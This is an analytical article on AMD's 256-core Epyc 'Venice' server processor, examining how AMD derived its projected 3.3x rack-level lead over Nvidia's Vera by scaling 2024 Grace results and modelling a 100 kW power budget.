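# AMD's 256-core Epyc "Venice" processor and its benchmark claims against Nvidia's Vera

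## Venice, Vera and the terms of the comparison

Venice is AMD's code name for the sixth generation of its Epyc server processors, sold as the Epyc 9006 series. The largest model, the Epyc 9996, has 256 cores. Vera is an 88-core server processor from Nvidia, which is better known for its GPUs, the chips that do most of the computation in AI models. AMD and Nvidia are selling these processors to the same customers, companies that build AI data centres. In the summer of 2026, AMD published two figures for the speed of Venice.

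On 9 June, AMD projected in *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026) that a rack of Venice servers would do 3.3 times the work of a rack of Vera servers within the same power budget. AMD calculated this figure from other test results and did not measure either rack. At the launch of Venice on 23 July, AMD claimed up to 1.7 times the AI performance of its previous generation, Turin. AMD measured this itself with the standard TPCx-AI test. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD’s 256-core Epyc 9996 ‘Venice’ claims up to a 3.4x jump*, the July figure compares the 256-core Venice with the 192-core Turin, not with Vera.

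### Why AI agents need ordinary processors

AMD and Nvidia both attribute demand for these chips to the spread of AI agents, which carry out tasks in steps instead of answering a single question. If a user asks an agent to fix a bug in a program, for example, a language model running on GPUs writes a change to the code. Other software then opens an isolated workspace (a sandbox), compiles the changed program, runs its tests and returns the output to the model, which uses it to produce the next step. That other software runs on a conventional processor, or CPU.

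In a white paper on the Venice architecture, AMD (2026) adds document retrieval, policy checks, database queries, encryption and logging to the list, and notes that one user request can start several of these jobs. The programs already exist for ordinary Linux servers. They branch often, and many of them wait on a disk, a network or another service. A GPU suits these programs poorly because it gets its speed from applying the same operation to many numbers at once. In its June post, AMD also argues that this work grows with the number of agents running at the same time, regardless of the model's size.

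AMD has a commercial interest in selling processors, but NVIDIA, whose main business is GPUs, gives much the same list of jobs for agents: compiling code, executing programs, compressing data and querying databases. SemiAnalysis (2026), which makes neither kind of chip, also wrote that AI training and inference (running finished models) now use CPUs more intensively. There is far less agreement on how many agents one processor can serve. According to StorageReview's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC Venice*, no standard benchmark for agent work exists, and AMD counts hardware threads as a stand-in for agents.

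CPUs do two jobs in an AI data centre, and the comparison with Vera depends on which one a buyer needs. A host processor sits in the same server as the GPUs and keeps them supplied with data. According to StorageReview, single-thread speed and bandwidth to the GPUs matter more for this job than the number of cores. AMD's *AAI 2026* (2026) describes the Helios rack, which has 72 GPUs and 18 Venice processors, or one host for every four GPUs. A processor that runs agents can sit in a server without GPUs, and the number of threads matters most for that job. AMD adds a third category, general-purpose servers, for the databases, storage and business applications that agents use.

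AMD makes different Venice models for these jobs. Nvidia has a single 88-core design, Vera, which it pairs with its GPUs in the Vera Rubin platform and also sells in a rack of 256. AMD's June rack claim concerns servers that run agents and the services around them. It does not cover how well either chip hosts GPUs.

### The Venice models

A core is a unit of the processor that can run a program by itself, and a thread is one stream of instructions. Each Venice core can work on two threads at once, so the 256-core Epyc 9996 can run 512 threads. The second thread mostly uses parts of the core that the first leaves idle, so two threads get less done on one core than they would on two.

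AMD builds the processor from smaller pieces of silicon called chiplets. The Epyc 9996 has eight computing chiplets with 32 cores each and two more chiplets for memory and input and output, according to xpu.pub's *AMD Scales Epyc 9006 “Venice” to 256 Cores*. Its compact Zen 6c cores take up less space, use less power and run at lower clock speeds than standard Zen 6 cores. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the computing chiplets on its 2 nm process, the newest it has in production for this class of chip. Each computing chiplet has 128 MB of L3 cache, which stores recently used data so that the cores don't have to wait for main memory. The processor has 1,024 MB of L3 cache in total, or 4 MB per core, compared with 2 MB per core in the 192-core Turin.

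Main memory connects through 16 channels. Each channel moves 8 bytes per transfer, and with the fastest modules it makes 12,800 million transfers a second:

16 × 8 bytes × 12,800 million per second = 1,638 GB/s

The 1.6 TB/s of memory bandwidth that AMD advertises for Venice requires MRDIMMs, memory modules that interleave data from two sets of memory chips. With ordinary DDR5 modules, which run at 8,000 million transfers a second, AMD lists 1,024 GB/s on its product page, less than Vera's peak of 1.2 TB/s.

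The same page lists the Epyc 9996 with a power rating of 600 W. Processor makers have long published a thermal design power (TDP), a wattage that server builders use to plan cooling and power supply. Starting with Venice, AMD uses the term Default CPU Power, which it defines as the total power of the computing and input/output chiplets at the stated performance. AMD treats the two ratings as comparable. Neither rating is a power-meter reading, and the same design can carry several ratings. StorageReview mentions a second 256-core model, the Epyc 9956, at 400 W.

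AMD offers high-frequency models with 64 or 96 standard Zen 6 cores for host servers and for software that depends on per-core speed. The 96-core Epyc 9686F reaches 5 GHz at 500 W, compared with 4.1 GHz for the 256-core model. The 9686F also has 128 lanes of PCIe, the connection to GPUs and other devices, compared with 96 on the Epyc 9996. The 64-core Epyc 9586F has the same top speed and power rating as the 9686F but a higher base clock, 3.75 GHz instead of 3.4 GHz.

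Reports disagree on the maximum core count for processors using the standard Zen 6 core. Tom's Hardware wrote in July that it was 128, while xpu.pub and StorageReview put it at 96. The cache sizes support 96. According to xpu.pub, a standard Zen 6 chiplet has 12 cores and 48 MB of L3, so eight of them provide 96 cores and 384 MB, matching AMD's listing for the Epyc 9686F. The 128-core Epyc 9756 has 512 MB, which equals four of the dense 128 MB chiplets but isn't a multiple of 48 MB.

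In its comparisons with Vera, AMD bases its claims about total throughput on the 256-core processor with dense cores and its claims about speed per core on models with 64 or 96 cores. A buyer therefore cannot get both advantages in one chip.

### Vera and the other processors

Vera uses the Arm instruction set, which is common in phones, and Nvidia designed Vera's Olympus cores itself. Epyc and Xeon processors use the older x86 set. Programs compiled for one set need recompiling for the other, and AMD emphasizes in its white paper the cost of switching for companies with large amounts of existing software.

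Each of Vera's 88 cores can run two threads, for a total of 176. Its memory is LPDDR5X, a low-power type, on replaceable modules. Tom's Hardware lists a memory capacity of up to 1.5 TB, a peak memory bandwidth of 1.2 TB/s and a processor TDP that operators can set between 250 and 450 W. AMD uses 450 W in its comparisons.

AMD's calculations include three other processors. AMD measures its progress against the 192-core Epyc 9965, a Turin model, and uses the 128-core Xeon 6980P for the comparison with Intel. The third is Grace, Nvidia's earlier server processor. AMD used test results from the Grace Superchip, which pairs two Grace processors, as the starting point for its estimate of Vera. The table's figures for the Epyc models and Vera, including Vera's cache, come from the makers' product pages. The figures for Grace come from ServeTheHome, and those for the Xeon come from StorageReview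 and an AMD infographic.

| Processor | Cores / threads | L3 cache | Memory | Peak bandwidth | Rated power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMD Epyc 9996 (Venice) | 256 / 512 | 1,024 MB | DDR5, 16 channels | 1,638 GB/s | 600 W |
| AMD Epyc 9965 (Turin) | 192 / 384 | 384 MB | DDR5, 12 channels | 614 GB/s | 500 W |
| Nvidia Vera | 88 / 176 | 164 MB | LPDDR5X | 1,200 GB/s | 450 W |
| Nvidia Grace | 72 / 72 | 114 MB | LPDDR5X | 512 GB/s | – |
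| Intel Xeon 6980P | 128 / 256 | – | DDR5, 12 channels | 845 GB/s | 500 W |

The Epyc 9996 has about 2.3 W of power and 6.4 GB/s of memory bandwidth per core, compared with about 5.1 W and 13.6 GB/s for Vera. A Vera core should be faster than a dense Venice core, but the whole Venice processor should do more work than the whole Vera. The high-frequency Epyc 9686F is much closer to Vera in design, with 5.2 W and 17 GB/s per core.

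For orders of a thousand, AMD lists the Epyc 9996 at $14,904 per processor and the Turin model at $11,988. StorageReview puts the Xeon at $13,955.

### How the makers count performance

A socket is the place on a circuit board that holds one processor, though people also use the word for the processor itself. A node is one server. In AMD's June model, every node has two sockets, so a Venice node has 512 cores and a Vera node has 176. A rack is the cabinet that holds the nodes, their power supply and their cooling. Nvidia's rack of 256 Vera processors is a product with a fixed layout and 22,528 cores. The rack in AMD's claim is hypothetical and holds as many nodes as 100 kW can power.

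The result can therefore depend on the unit of comparison. A processor with three times as many cores as its rival may outperform it by a wide margin per socket and by a smaller margin per rack if each node needs more power, but perform worse per core.

Many of the scores behind the claims are SPECrate results. SPEC, an industry body, publishes suites of real programs such as compilers and data compressors. For a SPECrate score, the tester runs many copies of each program at once, usually enough to occupy every core or thread, and records how much work the machine completes. This measure of throughput is a poor guide to how quickly one copy would finish on an otherwise idle machine. The scores here come from two versions of the suite, SPEC CPU 2017 and SPEC CPU 2026, and are not comparable across versions.

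Per-core performance is the throughput score divided by the number of cores. StorageReview reports published SPECrate 2017 integer scores of 3,240 for the 192-core Epyc 9965 (Turin) and 2,510 for the 128-core Xeon 6980P, each with its maker's own compiler. The Epyc leads by 29% in total throughput, but the Xeon leads by 16% per core.

AMD combines several tests into one number by taking the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of n results. Suppose processor A is twice as fast as processor B on one test and half as fast on another. The ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their geometric mean is √(2 × 0.5) = 1, a draw. The ordinary average, 1.25, would make A look 25% faster, but with A as the baseline, it would make B look 25% faster. The geometric mean avoids this contradiction, which is why testers use it for ratios. But it gives every test the same weight, and a buyer who runs mostly databases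 may care about only one of them. The 3.3 in AMD's June claim is a geometric mean of six such ratios.

### From announcement to shipping

The order of events explains why AMD had to estimate in June what it could measure later.

- **March 2026:** Nvidia gave details of Vera. Tom's Hardware reported that the chip was in full production and would reach Nvidia's partners in the second half of the year.
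- **21 May:** AMD (2026) announced that production of Venice was ramping up at TSMC in Taiwan.
- **26 May:** Phoronix, a site that tests hardware under Linux, published benchmarks of Vera, which AMD took as an input for its own estimate.
- **9 June:** AMD published the rack claim, with a separate document on the method, AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026).
- **23 July:** AMD launched Venice with measured results. Nvidia had published its first SPEC CPU 2026 scores for Vera a few days earlier.
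- **10 November:** AMD declared the first Venice models generally available, and Tom's Hardware published its own tests in Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC ‘Venice’ deep dive and benchmarking*.

Customers could not yet buy a Venice server at the July launch. StorageReview wrote at the time that the processors were in production, that systems from AMD's partners would follow in the fourth quarter, and that Vera had not shipped either. The November release covers the models for AMD's larger socket, SP7, including the Epyc 9996 and the high-frequency versions. Gibson (2026) reported in *AMD showcases 6th Gen AMD EPYC processors* that all the leading server vendors were shipping systems with them. Cloud customers had to wait longer. On 10 November, Microsoft Azure had Venice machines in preview and Oracle's were still to come, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Makes Zen 6 EPYC Chips Available as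 Cloud Services Advance* (2026).

AMD plans smaller Venice models, with 8 to 128 cores, for the first half of 2027. Verano follows in the second half, with up to 72 cores and the same type of low-power memory as Vera. Tom's Hardware called Verano the most direct competitor to Vera in AMD's range. AMD did not include Verano in either of its summer claims.

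## How AMD estimated Vera's speed without testing it

AMD had no measurements of Vera in June 2026, so it started from Grace. For each of the six workloads in the rack model, AMD took a result for the two-processor Grace Superchip and multiplied it by the same factor:

estimated result of a Vera node = result of the Grace Superchip × 1.63

The factor is Vera's overall gain over Grace in a Phoronix review of 26 May 2026, two weeks before AMD's post.

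AMD sets Vera's result to 1 on every workload and states the other processors' results as multiples of it, so any error in the Vera estimate directly changes AMD's lead. If a real Vera node is 20% faster than AMD estimated, the 3.3 multiple falls to 2.75.

### The Grace results from 2024

The Grace figures go back to a July 2024 post in which AMD (2024) compared the Superchip with servers using its fourth-generation Epyc processors, the generation before Turin. AMD vice president Raghu Nambiar wrote that post, and Futurum Group's *Can AMD EPYC Extend Its Lead Over Vera and Xeon* notes that he also wrote the June 2026 post with the rack claim.

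AMD ran only four of the six tests on Grace. These used the web server NGINX, two programs that keep data in memory for fast retrieval (Redis and Memcached), and the MySQL database under TPROC-C, a test that simulates order processing. Nobody had published an official SPEC CPU 2017 result for Grace, so AMD used Nvidia's own estimate of 740 for the integer throughput score. The Java result, a peak of 247,011 operations per second, comes from SPEC's public database.

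The last two columns give AMD's 2024 results for one and two Epyc 9754 processors, with 128 cores each, as multiples of the Grace Superchip's results.

| Workload | Source of the Grace result | One Epyc 9754 | Two Epyc 9754 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECrate 2017 integer | Nvidia's estimate | 1.33 | 2.64 |
| Server-side Java | SPEC database, July 2024 | 1.81 | 3.58 |
| NGINX | AMD test, no date given | 1.27 | 2.56 |
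| Redis | AMD test, March 2024 | 1.15 | 2.29 |
| Memcached | AMD test, April 2024 | 1.16 | 2.26 |
| MySQL TPROC-C | AMD test, April 2024 | 1.58 | 2.16 |

For NGINX, Redis and Memcached, AMD divided each machine into small groups of cores, ran a separate copy of the server program on each group and added up the requests the copies handled. The programs that sent the requests ran on the same machine. Grace ran 18 copies with eight cores each. In the Redis test, two Epyc 9754 processors ran 64 copies with eight threads each. For MySQL, AMD used virtual machines, nine on Grace and 32 on the two-processor Epyc server.

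This design measures the total work of a fully loaded machine, which suits processors with many threads. The servers also differed in more than their processors. In the MySQL test, the Epyc server had 3 TB of memory and six solid-state drives, while the Grace server had 480 GB and two drives. Database performance can depend heavily on both, so these differences may explain part of the MySQL gap. Multiplying Grace's result by 1.63 to estimate Vera's carries over any resulting disadvantage.

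### The Phoronix review

Michael Larabel, who founded Phoronix, tested Vera at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara months before customers could buy the chip. Nvidia had invited him to run some of the first public benchmarks, according to *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks* (Larabel, 2026). The machine had one Vera with a peak power rating of 450 W. It ran Ubuntu 24.04 with a Linux 6.18 kernel that Nvidia had patched, and Larabel used the GCC 16.1 compiler, which can optimize programs for Vera's Olympus cores.

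As a condition of the review, Nvidia asked for tests relevant to the data-centre work it intends Vera to do, and Larabel called the result a "small subset" of what he normally prefers to run, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*. But he already used these tests on other server processors, and readers can run them on their own machines. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC* reported that Nvidia did not permit power measurements. The chip was a pre-production unit, and Nvidia was still working on its power management, so later tuning could make the Vera on sale faster or more efficient than the one reviewed.

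The tests covered:

- compiling large programs, including the Linux kernel and the hardware simulator gem5
- memory bandwidth, with a test called STREAM
- AV1 video encoding and 7-Zip file compression
- Python, Java and the scripting language Lua
- databases, including ClickHouse.

Larabel compared Vera with Grace, several Turin models and Intel's Xeon 6980P. According to a TechPowerUp report that erek quotes in the hardware forum post *NVIDIA "Vera" CPU Benchmarked*, the Turin models included the Epyc 9755, 9575F and 9475F, and Larabel tested the Xeon singly and in pairs. The report's list does not include the 192-core Epyc 9965, which AMD uses in its June model.

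Vera was 63% faster than Grace, 10% faster than the 64-core Epyc 9575F and 55% faster than the 128-core Xeon 6980P in the geometric mean of all the tests. Mujtaba says the Grace comparison was between one 88-core Vera chip and one 72-core Grace chip, and TechPowerUp says the Xeon result was also for a single processor. The Epyc result appears to be for one chip too, since Larabel refers to a single "processor" and Mujtaba gives a total of 64 cores. Vera's average also beat those of the two-processor servers in the review, which TechPowerUp attributed to programs that scale badly across two sockets.

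#### How much the results varied

Tom's Hardware noted that Vera did not win most of the tests outright. Much of its average lead came from three very large wins, in a Lua calculation, ClickHouse and a set of Java programs called Renaissance. A geometric mean reduces the effect of such results but does not eliminate it. In a set of ten tests, one fourfold win raises the mean by 15% even if the other nine are draws.

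The other results were closer. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's first in-house CPU benchmarked, beats x86 and ARM chips alike*, Vera and the Epyc chips each won some of the video encoding tests, and Vera's performance per core in 7-Zip was almost 20% better than that of any x86 chip. Only the Epyc 9575F outperformed Vera per core in the gem5 compilation.

Vera's gain over Grace differs most clearly from the 1.63x average in memory bandwidth. Vera sustained about 1,080 GB/s in STREAM, or 90% of its 1,200 GB/s peak. Grace's theoretical peak is 512 GB/s, so Vera was at least 2.1 times as fast on this test. If the average includes STREAM, the other tests must have averaged less than 1.63x.

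### Nvidia's reading of the same review

Nvidia published a post about the review on the same day. It rounded the gain over Grace to 1.6x and repeated the 10% lead over the Epyc 9575F. It also claimed a 1.5x lead over a "latest-generation 128-core x86 processor", which it did not name, though the figure fits the result for the Xeon. Nvidia described its conditions mildly, saying the scope of the tests was "centered on the agentic workloads Vera was designed for".

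Some of Nvidia's figures need to be read as carefully as AMD's. Nvidia wrote that Vera compiled the Linux kernel twice as fast per core as a 128-core processor. Vera has 88 cores, so the whole chip was about 1.4 times as fast (2 × 88 ÷ 128). Its time of 20 seconds was the fastest that Phoronix had measured. Nvidia also praised Vera's performance within its power limit, although the review contained no power measurements. Nvidia put the memory's power at less than 30 W, but Larabel had written around 50 W or less.

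Nvidia used the review to show that one Vera beats the best x86 processors, while AMD used it to argue that Vera falls far behind them. In the review, one Vera did 1.55 times the work of one Xeon 6980P, but in AMD's model, a server with two of the same Xeons does about 1.7 times the work of a server with two Veras.

Much of this reversal probably comes from the choice of programs. Many of Larabel's tests run one large job, which finishes soonest on a moderate number of fast cores. AMD's tests run dozens of small jobs side by side, which favors chips with more total cores and threads. Futurum Group also says that AMD's six workloads are highly parallel and that AMD chose them from the services that grow with the number of agents. Many buyers run such services in bulk, so the choice is defensible. But AMD used only the review's ratio of Vera to Grace and left out its direct comparisons of Vera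 with x86 chips.

### Whether 1.63 applies to other programs

None of AMD's six workloads is among the review's reported tests. The nearest matches are Java and databases, but the programs differ. For example, ClickHouse analyses large tables, while TPROC-C handles many small transactions.

Vera's true gains over Grace could vary by program because some parts of the hardware improved more than others. Vera has 1.22 times as many cores as Grace, 1.44 times as much L3 cache, 2.3 times the peak memory bandwidth and 2.4 times as many threads. Its cores also have a new design and twice the L2 cache, a smaller and faster store beside each core. Programs that need little from memory gain mainly from the extra cores and higher speed per core, while programs that wait on memory can gain more than twofold.

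AMD's overall average can still be accurate despite this variation, because high and low gains offset each other in a geometric mean. Suppose Vera is actually 1.2 times as fast as Grace on one workload and 2.2 times as fast on another. The geometric mean is √(1.2 × 2.2) = 1.62, almost exactly AMD's factor, but the estimates for the individual workloads would still be wrong. For example, AMD's model estimates that Venice is 4.05 times as fast as Vera on the relational database. If Vera were 2.2 times as fast as Grace on that workload, the figure would be 3.0.

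In its June post, AMD argued that its lead holds across all the workloads and does not depend on one favourable benchmark. This consistency is weak evidence in Vera's case, because AMD used one multiplier for all six rows. The differences between the rows therefore reflect how Epyc compares with Grace, not where Vera is strong or weak.

The most common objection is to Nvidia's influence on the tests. Overclock3D's *AMD claims huge CPU advantage over Nvidia’s “Vera” chips* noted that AMD had not tested Vera and that its multiplier came from workloads Nvidia wanted to highlight. HotHardware had already urged caution about the review for a similar reason, since the approved tests let Vera benefit from its memory bandwidth.

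This objection would, if anything, mean that AMD understated Venice's lead. If Nvidia's selection of tests exaggerated Vera's gain over Grace, then 1.63 is too high, so AMD's estimate of Vera's speed is also too high and Venice's true lead is larger than 3.3. The selection may, however, have had little effect on this ratio. A test that suits both of Nvidia's chips raises Vera's score relative to the Xeon but not relative to Grace, and a commenter in erek's forum thread noted that Grace also did well in some of the tests that Vera won by a wide margin.

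A Vera core, however, runs two threads, while a Grace core runs one. A second thread helps most when the first often has to wait, as it does in Redis, Memcached and web serving. AMD's method of running many copies would also put all 176 threads of each Vera to work, while a single compilation or script may leave many of them idle. The true gain over Grace on these server workloads could therefore well exceed 1.63, which would reduce AMD's lead. Larabel noted that Nvidia claimed twice the performance of Grace.

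### From one processor to two

The factor of 1.63 compares one Vera with one Grace. AMD applied it to pairs, which works only if a second processor helps both designs equally:

ratio for two processors = 1.63 × (gain from a second Vera ÷ gain from a second Grace)

This assumption is mild for most of the six workloads. The copies of NGINX or Redis work independently, so the two processors exchange little data. AMD's 2024 data for the Epyc 9754 support this, since adding a second processor multiplied the result by 1.95 to 2.02 on five of the workloads. If a second Vera raised performance by 90% and a second Grace by 95%, the factor would fall only from 1.63 to 1.59.

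MySQL is the exception, because a second Epyc 9754 multiplied the result by only 1.37, and two 96-core Epyc 9654 processors matched two of the 128-core 9754s (2.17 and 2.16 times Grace). Something other than the number of cores seems to have limited the test, perhaps the drives or the traffic between the processors. A one-processor ratio is little help in predicting how two Veras would perform under such a limit.

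The review had only one Vera to test, so it could not settle the question. According to ServeTheHome, Nvidia reported in July that a server with two Veras scored 925 on SPEC CPU 2026 integer throughput, against 898 for an Epyc 9755 system. These scores are Nvidia's own and come from a newer suite than the one in AMD's June model, but they place Vera much closer to Turin than AMD's estimate did.

### The age of the Grace data

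By June 2026 the Grace results were about two years old. AMD had run its server tests in spring 2024 on Ubuntu 22.04 with a 5.15 kernel. The exact date of the NGINX test is unknown because AMD's endnote gives only the placeholder "DATE". In a post written after Turin launched, AMD repeated the 2024 comparisons and promised an update with the newer processors.

Grace was new in 2024, and software for a new processor usually improves as developers learn to use it. If Grace would score higher with current software, AMD's estimate for Vera is too low by the same proportion. The multiplier corrects for this only if Larabel's Grace figures came from equally old software and his Vera figures came from newer software.

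The SPECrate figure of 740 has a different weakness. Nvidia supplied it and had a strong incentive to publish a high score, so it is more likely to favor Vera than to count against it.

### Working backwards from AMD's table

AMD published relative results for whole racks but not the scores behind them. In its model, 0.85 Turin servers fit in the power budget of one Vera server, so dividing a Turin rack result by 0.85 gives the result for one server. Multiplying that by 1.63 gives the result relative to the Grace Superchip. Comparing this with the 2024 figures for two Epyc 9754 processors shows how much faster Turin must be than its predecessor for AMD's numbers to be consistent.

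| Workload | Turin rack ÷ Vera rack | Turin server ÷ Vera server | Implied gain, Epyc 9965 over Epyc 9754 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECrate 2017 integer | 1.60 | 1.88 | 1.16 |
| Server-side Java | 2.93 | 3.45 | 1.57 |
| NGINX | 2.37 | 2.79 | 1.78 |
| Redis | 2.23 | 2.62 | 1.87 |
| Memcached | 2.49 | 2.93 | 2.11 |
| MySQL TPROC-C | 2.91 | 3.42 | 2.58 |

The Epyc 9965 has 1.5 times as many cores as the 9754, and its published two-processor SPECrate score of 3,240 is 1.66 times the older model's 1,950. Given these figures, the implied gains for Java, NGINX and Redis are plausible, but those in the SPECrate and MySQL rows are not.

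On SPECrate, the stated method gives 740 × 1.63 = 1,206 for a Vera server. Two Epyc 9965 processors, at 3,240, would then be 2.7 times as fast, but AMD's table implies 1.88 times. AMD must have used a higher score for Vera or a lower one for the Epyc 9965s than these sources give, and either choice favours Vera.

The MySQL discrepancy puts Vera at a disadvantage. A 2.58-fold gain from one Epyc generation to the next is hard to explain with 1.5 times the cores. The most likely reason is that the test changed. AMD dates its Epyc 9965 data to internal testing in October 2024, half a year after the Grace tests. Newer software or different settings could have removed whatever slowed the two-processor servers in the spring. Grace's result, and therefore Vera's estimate, would still reflect the older, slower test.

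AMD's references do not resolve this. Its method document cites a published post for its Grace, Xeon 6980P and Epyc 9965 data, but the link leads to the July 2024 post. That post covers neither the Xeon 6980P nor the Epyc 9965, which AMD had not yet launched.

### AMD's defence

AMD disclosed its method. Its June post describes the Vera and Venice figures as modelled and projected, and links to a method document. The document shows that AMD started from Grace, gives the factor of 1.63 and links to the Phoronix review, so readers who disagree with the factor can substitute another. AMD also wrote in the document that its estimates offer a "directional comparison rather than direct measured rack benchmarks".

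AMD also had little chance to run its own tests on Vera at the time. Nvidia had delivered the first Veras to a few AI companies and cloud providers, and even a reviewer had to travel to Nvidia's offices to use one. From the published figures, AMD chose one that an outside tester had obtained under conditions Nvidia had set.

AMD presented its estimates less carefully than it made them. Its results table marks Vera's figure as an estimate only on the SPECrate row, although AMD calculated all six Vera figures by the same multiplication. In its June post, AMD claims "clear rack-scale leadership", although nobody had measured Vera's side of the comparison. A later footnote in AMD's *The Agentic Era Runs on a CPU Foundation* attributes the results to AMD testing, third-party data and projections, but only the linked documents explain that AMD derived the Vera figures from Grace figures.

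### How far an error could move the result

With everything else unchanged, AMD's lead shrinks in proportion as the multiplier grows:

lead of Venice = 3.30 × 1.63 ÷ true gain of Vera over Grace

If Vera is twice as fast as Grace, as Nvidia claims, AMD's lead would fall to 2.7 times. A gain of 2.4 times, equal to the increase in threads, would reduce it to 2.2. Vera would need to be 5.4 times as fast as Grace to match Venice, and nothing in the review suggests a gain that large, so an error in the multiplier alone could exaggerate AMD's lead considerably but not reverse it.

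The choice of Grace as the starting point matters more. AMD could have estimated Vera's speed from the Xeon 6980P, which it had tested itself and which Larabel had compared directly with Vera. In the review, one Xeon was 1 ÷ 1.55 = 0.65 times as fast as one Vera. AMD's model has 0.85 Xeon servers per Vera server, so a Xeon rack would be 0.55 times as fast as a Vera rack. In the same model, a Venice rack is 3.30 ÷ 1.46 = 2.26 times as fast as a Xeon rack, so it would be 2.26 × 0.55 = 1.24 times as fast as a Vera rack.

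This is not a better estimate of server throughput, because large numbers of cores raise scores only a little in Larabel's tests. But the two calculations give leads of 3.3 and 1.24 from the same review and the same rack model.

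## How a 100 kW rack limit produces the figure of 3.3

AMD's June model reduces each rack to two numbers and multiplies them:

rack performance = nodes that 100 kW can power × performance of one node

AMD estimated each node's performance by scaling up older results, using Grace's for Vera and Turin's for Venice. The number of nodes in a rack depends on how much power each one needs, which AMD published only as a multiple of a Vera node's power.

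| Relative to Vera | Vera | Xeon 6980P | Turin (Epyc 9965) | Venice (256 cores) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of one node | 1.00 | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.41 |
| Nodes per rack | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| Cores per node | 1.00 | 1.45 | 2.18 | 2.90 |
| Cores per rack | 1.00 | 1.24 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

A Venice node needs 1.41 times the power of a Vera node, so the same supply can run 0.71 times as many Venice nodes (1 ÷ 1.41). Each Venice node must therefore do 1.41 times the work of a Vera node for the two racks to do the same total work.

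The 100 kW has almost no effect on the result, because it appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out:

lead of Venice = (Venice node performance ÷ Vera node performance) ÷ (Venice node power ÷ Vera node power)

The 3.3 figure is a ratio of performance per watt, so a 50 kW rack or a whole building would give the same result, apart from rounding to whole nodes. HotHardware's *AMD Claims 256-Core Zen 6 EPYC CPU Smokes NVIDIA Vera* described AMD's rack results in terms of performance per watt. The formula assumes that a rack has room for as many nodes as the power supply can run.

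### The six workloads

AMD chose six established tests to represent the services around AI agents. The table shows the settings AMD (2024) used in its Grace tests, which are the basis for the Vera estimates.

| Test | What it does | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| SPECrate 2017 integer | Runs many copies of programs such as compilers and data compressors | General computing |
| Server-side Java (SPECjbb2015) | Simulates a retailer's computer system, with till requests, online purchases and data mining | Business logic |
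| NGINX with the WRK tool | Fetches a small fixed file over and over, with 400 connections per client | Web front ends and the gateway that receives requests |
| Redis | Reads and writes small items in memory, with 512 connections per client | Fast storage of data that agents look up |
| Memcached | Reads ten cached items for every one it writes | A cache for the results of database and API calls |
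| TPROC-C on MySQL | Processes orders for a simulated business with many warehouses | Transactional databases |

The six tests are reasonable choices for the services that agents call, but AMD acknowledged in its June post that they do not model a complete agent system. The largest omission is the work agents do in sandboxes, which is central to Nvidia's case for Vera. None of the tests measures that work directly, although SPECrate includes a compiler.

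AMD filled the gap six weeks later with *Agentic AI* (2026). Its engineers recorded commands agents had issued in real sessions, such as file searches, compression, encryption and image editing, and replayed them on each processor until throughput stopped rising. The July tests still included NGINX, Redis and a transactional MySQL test, but not SPECrate, SPECjbb or Memcached. AMD ran them on its own processors, Intel's Xeon 6980P and Amazon's Graviton5, but not on Vera.

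Three of the six June tests (NGINX, Redis and Memcached) consist of very large numbers of small, independent requests. Together they carry half the weight in AMD's average. A buyer whose agents mostly compile software would want different weights.

For Java, AMD used SPECjbb's peak number of operations per second. SPECjbb also has a second score, for throughput within limits on response time, which is closer to what a waiting user notices. In AMD's 2024 endnotes, which list both, two Epyc 9754 processors achieved 3.58 times the Grace Superchip's peak score and 6.25 times its second score (383,660 against 61,383), so the score AMD used was the more favorable one to Nvidia.

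### From six results to one

AMD's results for whole racks, with Vera set to 1, are as follows.

| Workload | Xeon 6980P | Turin (Epyc 9965) | Venice (256 cores) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPECrate 2017 integer | 1.47 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Server-side Java | 2.34 | 2.93 | 3.76 |
| NGINX | 1.18 | 2.37 | 3.30 |
| Redis | 1.31 | 2.23 | 3.10 |
| Memcached | 0.93 | 2.49 | 3.47 |
| MySQL TPROC-C | 1.99 | 2.91 | 4.05 |
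| Geometric mean | 1.46 | 2.37 | 3.30 |

The averages are correct. For Venice, the product of the six results is 1,297, and its sixth root is 3.30. The products for Turin and the Xeon are 179.5 and 9.84, which give 2.38 and 1.46. The Turin figure differs from the published average by 0.01 because the published rows are rounded.

Venice's lead ranges from 2.40 on SPECrate to 4.05 on the database. No single row changes the average much. It would be 3.17 without the database and 3.52 without SPECrate. Vera leads in only one cell of the table, against the Xeon on Memcached.

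AMD assigns Turin and Xeon nodes the same power, so the ratio of their rack results is also the ratio of their node results. In the SPECrate row, that ratio is 1.60 ÷ 1.47 = 1.09, a 9% lead for Turin, while the makers' published scores put it 29% ahead. AMD probably used other scores here, perhaps from running both processors with the same compiler. This would also explain part of the mismatch between Turin and Vera in the same row.

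#### What 3.3 means for one node and one core

Because the rack has fewer Venice nodes, each one must be much more than 3.3 times as fast as a Vera node:

3.30 × 1.41 = 4.65

Both kinds of node have two processors, so AMD's model also has one Venice processor doing 4.65 times the work of one Vera. Venice has 2.91 times as many cores. Dividing by that number gives the work per core:

4.65 ÷ 2.91 = 1.60

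A dense Venice core would therefore have to do 60% more work than a Vera core on average, and almost twice as much on the database. This is hard to believe, because the Venice core has less than half the rated power and memory bandwidth of a Vera core.

AMD's other June estimates add to the doubt. In the same document, AMD projected that a 96-core Venice, with larger and faster cores, would do 1.11 times the work of Vera per core on SPECrate. The SPECrate row in the rack table implies a per-core ratio of 2.40 × 1.41 ÷ 2.91 = 1.16 for the dense 256-core model, which means the slower type of core would outperform the faster one.

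The estimate of Vera's speed is the most likely weak point. If Vera were 2.6 times as fast as Grace instead of 1.63 times, Venice and Vera would be equally fast per core, and Venice's rack lead would fall from 3.3 to about 2.1, all of it due to having more cores per watt.

### The power of a node

AMD derived its power ratios from "processor TDPs and component estimates" and published no wattages for the nodes, but these can be partly reconstructed from the ratios. Dividing Venice's ratio (1.41) by Turin's (1.18) gives 1.195, almost exactly the ratio of their rated powers (600 W to 500 W, or 1.2). AMD did not list the 600 W rating until July, but its June figures are consistent with that rating.

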